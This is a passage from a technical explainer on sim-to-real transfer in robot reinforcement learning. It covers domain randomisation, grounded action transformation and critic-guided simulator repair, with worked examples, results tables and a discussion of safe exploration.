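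*How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) found the same pattern on a small quadcopter. Too little randomisation made the aircraft hold its height less accurately, and too much made its control significantly worse overall. The paper recommends varying mass, inertia and motor properties by 10% to 20%, and suggests that a controller for orientation alone may need none. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) tested several learning algorithms in simulation. It found that randomising over narrow ranges often worked better than training on a single simulator, but that widening the ranges further could undo the gain. The best width depended on both the task and the algorithm.

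Work on robot hands still widens randomisation ranges automatically. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) trained a simulated Allegro hand to turn a cube, using ranges that grew as the policy improved, much as in 2019. *HORIZON* (2026) widens the ranges for one group of parameters at a time, such as contact or body inertia, so that researchers can tell which group caused a failure.

Some teams randomise fewer parameters instead. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) varied far fewer than an earlier project, over wider ranges, and found this easier to tune. Randomising the motor gains brought no clear benefit on the real bicycle. In simulation, policies trained with and without randomisation performed about equally well, so the team could not have used simulated scores to decide whether to randomise at all.

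## Repairing the simulator where the policy exploits it

If every simulated catapult lacks a spring that the real one has, running more simulations cannot reveal it, but one real launch can. At the setting that looks best in simulation, the model predicts a height of 11 m on Venus, while a catapult with the second spring would reach about 55 m. An engineer can use such a discrepancy to correct the simulator and then retrain the policy. SimOpt and BayRn also learn from real trials, but they only choose values for parameters that the simulator already has. Other methods can add effects for which it has no parameter. Because real trials are expensive, these methods try to make the simulator accurate in the situations that policies will reach rather than everywhere.

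### Correcting the model along the robot's path

Abbeel, Quigley and Ng (2006), in *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning*, kept a crude model and added corrections from a recorded trial. For moment t of the trial, the corrected model is

prediction = f(s, a) + [s′ₜ − f(sₜ, aₜ)]

where f is the crude model, sₜ and aₜ are the recorded state and action, and s′ₜ is the state that really followed. The corrected model reproduces the recorded trial exactly. The algorithm uses it to work out a small improvement to the policy, runs the new policy on the real system and calculates new corrections.

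If a voltage tilts the modelled plate by 5° but the real one by 3°, the correction is −2°. The corrected model still exaggerates the effect of extra voltage, but it predicts the right direction, which is often sufficient for choosing the next small change. Abbeel and colleagues obtained near-optimal performance on the real system with a crude model and a few real trials.

These corrections apply only close to the recorded path. Hanna and Stone (2017), in *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, trained neural networks to supply a correction for any state. Their robot was the NAO, a small humanoid with 25 joints, and the simulator's main fault was that its joints reached their target angles almost at once. The method leaves the physics engine alone and changes the commands it receives:

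1. Record the current policy on the robot, and train one network to predict how the real joints respond to a command.
2. Record the same policy in the simulator, and train a second network to find the simulated command that produces a given movement.
3. During training, intercept each command, predict the real movement with the first network, and send the simulator the command that the second network gives for that movement.
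4. Test the best resulting policies on the robot.

If the policy commands a knee to turn by 10° and the real knee would turn only 6° in that time, the simulator receives a command that turns the simulated knee by 6°.

Each round took 65 real walks and 30,000 simulated ones. Two rounds raised the walking speed by 43%, from 19.5 to 28.0 cm/s. The starting point was a hand-designed walk at 75% of its maximum speed setting. At the full setting, that walk reached 24.3 cm/s, so the learned walk was 15% faster than the hand-designed walk's top speed.

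Hanna and Stone also ran ten trials of each method with a second simulator in place of the robot. Training without correction failed to find a stable improvement in seven trials, training with added noise in five, and the new method in one. The new method's advantage over no correction is unlikely to be due to chance, but its advantage over added noise could be. Hanna and Stone expect the method to break down when outside forces resist the robot, as in contact with the ground or an object, because there may then be no command that reproduces the real movement in the simulator. The method also assumes that the robot responds predictably. According to the *SGAT poster*, a successor that also models randomness used a simulator with flat ground to learn a NAO walk for uneven ground.

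### Collecting data where the new policy goes

A correction learned from the old policy's movements becomes less accurate as the policy changes. In the test with two simulators, the best policy appeared on average in the third of ten rounds of policy updates, and later policies fitted the simulator's remaining errors. Ross and Bagnell (2012) had already worked out, in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, how much harm this mismatch between the old data and the new policy can do.

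Let c(π) be the largest ratio between how often policy π reaches any state and action and how often the recordings contain them. If a manoeuvre makes up one in 10,000 recorded transitions and the policy spends a tenth of its time on it, c is at least 1,000. For a model fitted once to a fixed set of recordings, they proved that

extra cost ≤ planning error + ½ [c(trained policy) + c(comparison policy)] · H · model error

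The extra cost is measured against any comparison policy, such as an expert's. The planning error is how much worse the trained policy does than the comparison policy inside the model, and H is a constant that is larger for longer tasks. The difficult term is c(trained policy), which nobody knows in advance and can be very large, because training tends to steer the policy to where data are scarce.

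Their remedy is to collect new data after every round of training, half by running the current policy and half from a fixed source such as an expert's flights, then to refit the model to everything collected so far. After enough rounds, the best policy found along the way satisfies

extra cost ≤ planning error + c(comparison policy) · H · model error

The unknown ratio no longer appears. Without the expert's half, the model might fit the states the current policy visits at the expense of those a better policy would visit.

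Neither result requires any available model to match the real system. If none does, the model error on the collected data stays high, so the engineer can tell that the model needs different equations. A poor fit can therefore reveal a structural error even when the simulation optimisation bias is zero.

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using a linear model to learn its motion. In one version, commands took effect a step late, which the model could not represent. They tried three sources of exploration data. The repeated method learned to hover well with all three. Fitting the model only to the exploration data worked with just one source in each version, although both methods received the same amount of data. The repeated method eventually hovered better than the expert controller. An older procedure that used the expert's flights only at the beginning soon stopped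 improving.

### A policy that looks for errors

Running the current policy reveals only the errors that this policy encounters, and the next one may find others. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore propose searching for errors deliberately. Their aim is to find the simulator that minimises

max over θ of |R(θ) − S(θ)|

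where R(θ) is a policy's average return on the real system, as before, and S(θ) is its average return in the simulator. An ordinary learned simulator minimises its average prediction error instead, and can be right 99% of the time but wrong about the one movement that a policy learns to repeat.

The search relies on a critic, a neural network that assigns a score to a state, an action and a next state. Training raises the score for next states recorded on the real system and lowers it for those the simulator predicts. The scores of two next states can differ by at most the distance between those states. Under this constraint, the largest possible difference between the average real and simulated scores is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. If the simulator predicts that a ball ends up at a height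 of 0.50 m and it really ends up at 0.45 m, the distance is 0.05 m.

The learner adjusts the simulator to reduce this difference, and a separate policy collects new data where the difference is large. The two take turns, so the critic always measures the errors of the latest simulator.

The main theorem treats the one-step error as a reward. Write e(s, a) for the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated outcomes of action a in state s. For every policy,

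|R(θ) − S(θ)| ≤ γ · L · E[e(s₀, a₀) + γe(s₁, a₁) + γ²e(s₂, a₂) + …]

where E is the average over trials on the real system. The sum on the right is a discounted return, with error in place of the usual reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore look for the policy that collects the most error, and γL times that maximum is a limit on how badly the simulator can misjudge any policy.

The theorem assumes that the simulator and the real system share the same states, actions and known reward function, though the paper extends it to learned rewards. It also requires a constant L such that, for every policy considered, moving the starting state by a distance d changes the simulated return by at most L·d. Dann and colleagues prove that L exists if the simulator, policy and reward respond smoothly enough. With γ = 0.99, their condition lets the distance between two nearby states grow by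 at most about 1% per step. A robot climbing stairs would break this condition if a millimetre's difference decided whether its foot cleared a stair or caught on it and made the robot fall. L might then be enormous or not exist.

The theorem proves only an upper bound, although they call it a duality between finding the worst-case policy and solving the error problem. The policy that collects the most error need not be the one whose simulated return is furthest from its real return. Their own example is a television showing static in the background. The static has no effect on the robot's return, so a simulator can leave it out and still give the correct return for every policy. But if the picture is part of the state, leaving it out produces a large one-step error, and a policy rewarded for error would turn the robot to watch the screen.

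### A gap in the wall

The paper demonstrates the method on a small navigation task. An agent moves in a unit square, by up to 0.1 in each direction per step. It starts near the left edge at (0.1, 0.5) and has to get past x = 0.9. A wall at x = 0.5 blocks the way except for a gap between y = 0.45 and y = 0.55. A wind pushes the agent down by 0.05 per step in the gap and just before it. An agent in the middle of the gap that doesn't correct for the wind hits the wall within two steps.

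The first data come from random actions at starting points spread evenly over the square. Few of these points fall in the windy area, although every successful route crosses it. If that area covers 1% of the square, leaving out the wind adds only 0.0005 to the simulator's average error. Dann and colleagues expect such a simulator to predict free movement nearly everywhere. A policy trained in it would go straight to the right and never learn to steer against the wind.

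The critic trained on these data estimates the largest errors along the wall and in the windy gap. The program then takes new samples in proportion to the estimated error. If the estimated error averages 0.05 in the windy 1% of the square and 0.0005 elsewhere, about half of the new samples will come from the windy area, compared with 1% of the first ones. After retraining, the simulator correctly predicts that an agent moving right through the gap drifts downwards.

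The example also shows why error alone is a poor reward. The agent can hold its position in the wind by steering upwards at 0.05 per step. Ignoring random noise, a policy that stays there collects an error of 0.05 at every step, or up to 5 in total with γ = 0.99, while one that crosses in two steps collects about 0.1. The bound is then dominated by a policy that nobody would want to use. For their larger experiments, Dann and colleagues therefore rewarded the data-collecting policy with

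α · task reward + estimated simulator error

where α sets how much the task matters. They note that a policy rewarded only for error might otherwise study the chaotic motion of a robot that has already fallen over.

### Five simulated systems

Dann and colleagues next tested the simulator's accuracy on five simulated systems, each with regions where small changes have large effects, such as ground contact and joint limits. The first recordings contained too few transitions from these sensitive regions. The baseline was an ordinary model fitted to those recordings alone. The prediction errors, averaged over five runs, were:

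| System (numbers in the state) | Everywhere, ordinary | Everywhere, repaired | Sensitive regions, ordinary | Sensitive regions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (3) | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher, a jointed arm (8) | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper (14) | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer (18) | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| Half-cheetah (23) | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

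The error in the sensitive regions fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, the overall error rose because improving the model in the sensitive regions made it somewhat less accurate in easy ones.

The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because only it could request data from the regions missing from the first recordings. A baseline given the same number of extra samples, spread evenly, would show how much of the improvement came from the critic. The half-cheetah results suggest that extra data alone could account for a good part of it, because the ordinary model was hardly worse in the sensitive regions than elsewhere, and the repaired model improved by the same amount in both.

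Sampling too heavily where the error is large can also backfire. On the hopper, the error in the sensitive regions was 0.077 when the program capped the weight of such samples at three times normal, and 0.119 when the cap was ten times. The paper proves that the contest between the two sides converges if both use learning algorithms that do nearly as well, on average, as the best fixed choice. Neural-network training has no such guarantee, so limits like the cap on sample weight have to be found by experiment.

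### Training a policy only in the repaired simulator

The last experiment tested whether better predictions lead to better policies. Each method could use up to a million steps in the target system to build a simulator. The researchers then trained a policy from scratch in that simulator, with no further access to the target, and ran it on the target to measure its return. The targets were again simulations, this time of four standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up first, swinging up a pendulum, and reaching for a point with an arm.

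The baseline collected its data with a policy that pursued only the task reward, while the new method gave equal weight to task reward and estimated error. Over five runs per task, policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks. Policies trained in the baseline's simulators did so only on balancing and achieved nothing useful on the other three.

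This comparison is fairer, since both methods had the same number of steps. It also shows that the benefit came from better data, because Dann and colleagues used the critic to guide data collection but fitted the final simulator with an ordinary prediction loss, as the baseline did. A policy that has learned to balance a pole rarely drops it, so its recordings contain little data on falling poles, and a new policy starting from random weights can exploit the simulator's wrong predictions about them. The experiment doesn't show that a critic is the best way to get more varied data, because it tested no other exploration method.

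A million steps would be a lot for a real robot. At 50 steps a second, they would take about five and a half hours, plus the time for 5,000 resets, since each trial here lasts 200 steps. With that much data, an ordinary learning algorithm could probably find a good policy directly on tasks this small. A repaired simulator is more valuable if engineers reuse it for many policies or tasks.

### Collecting data in the suspect region

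Dann and colleagues' method requires choosing where to sample, which they list as a limitation. In the wall example and the five accuracy tests, the program could place the system in any state. A real robot has to reach the chosen state by following a policy trained in a simulator that is known to be wrong there.

Collecting real data in states that the simulator models poorly can be dangerous. Abbeel and Ng, in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that driving an autonomous helicopter towards such states may well crash it. Rewarding a policy for simulator error trains it to seek them out. If the simulator models hard landings badly, hard landings earn the most reward. Adding the task reward discourages this behaviour but doesn't prevent it. The two G1 humanoids that broke in the *ASAP* project were collecting the real data needed to correct the simulator's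 actions.

Abbeel and Ng propose starting from a teacher's demonstration, and show that near-optimal performance then requires no deliberate exploration, because the recordings already cover the states a good policy needs. This works for a helicopter with an expert pilot, but not for a movement that nobody can demonstrate. Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, instead restrict exploration to safe policies. Their framework works with any exploration bonus, including one based on estimated simulator error. But someone still has to judge in advance which policies are safe, and the simulator is least reliable where that bonus is highest.

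Domain randomisation avoids this danger during training because it needs no data from the robot. A policy trained on varied winds could have learned to steer through the gap before any agent entered it. But the engineer would have had to think of wind and add it to the simulator. Repair can find an effect that nobody thought of, provided the data include it.

*Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) contrasts randomisation, which seeks a policy that works in any environment, with this kind of correction, which it calls grounding and which seeks the best performance in one environment. A policy trained in a simulator fitted to one robot doesn't need to be cautious about floors or motors that the robot will never encounter. But robots change, as OpenAI's hand did between its two projects, and a simulator corrected for the old hand would have needed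 new data.
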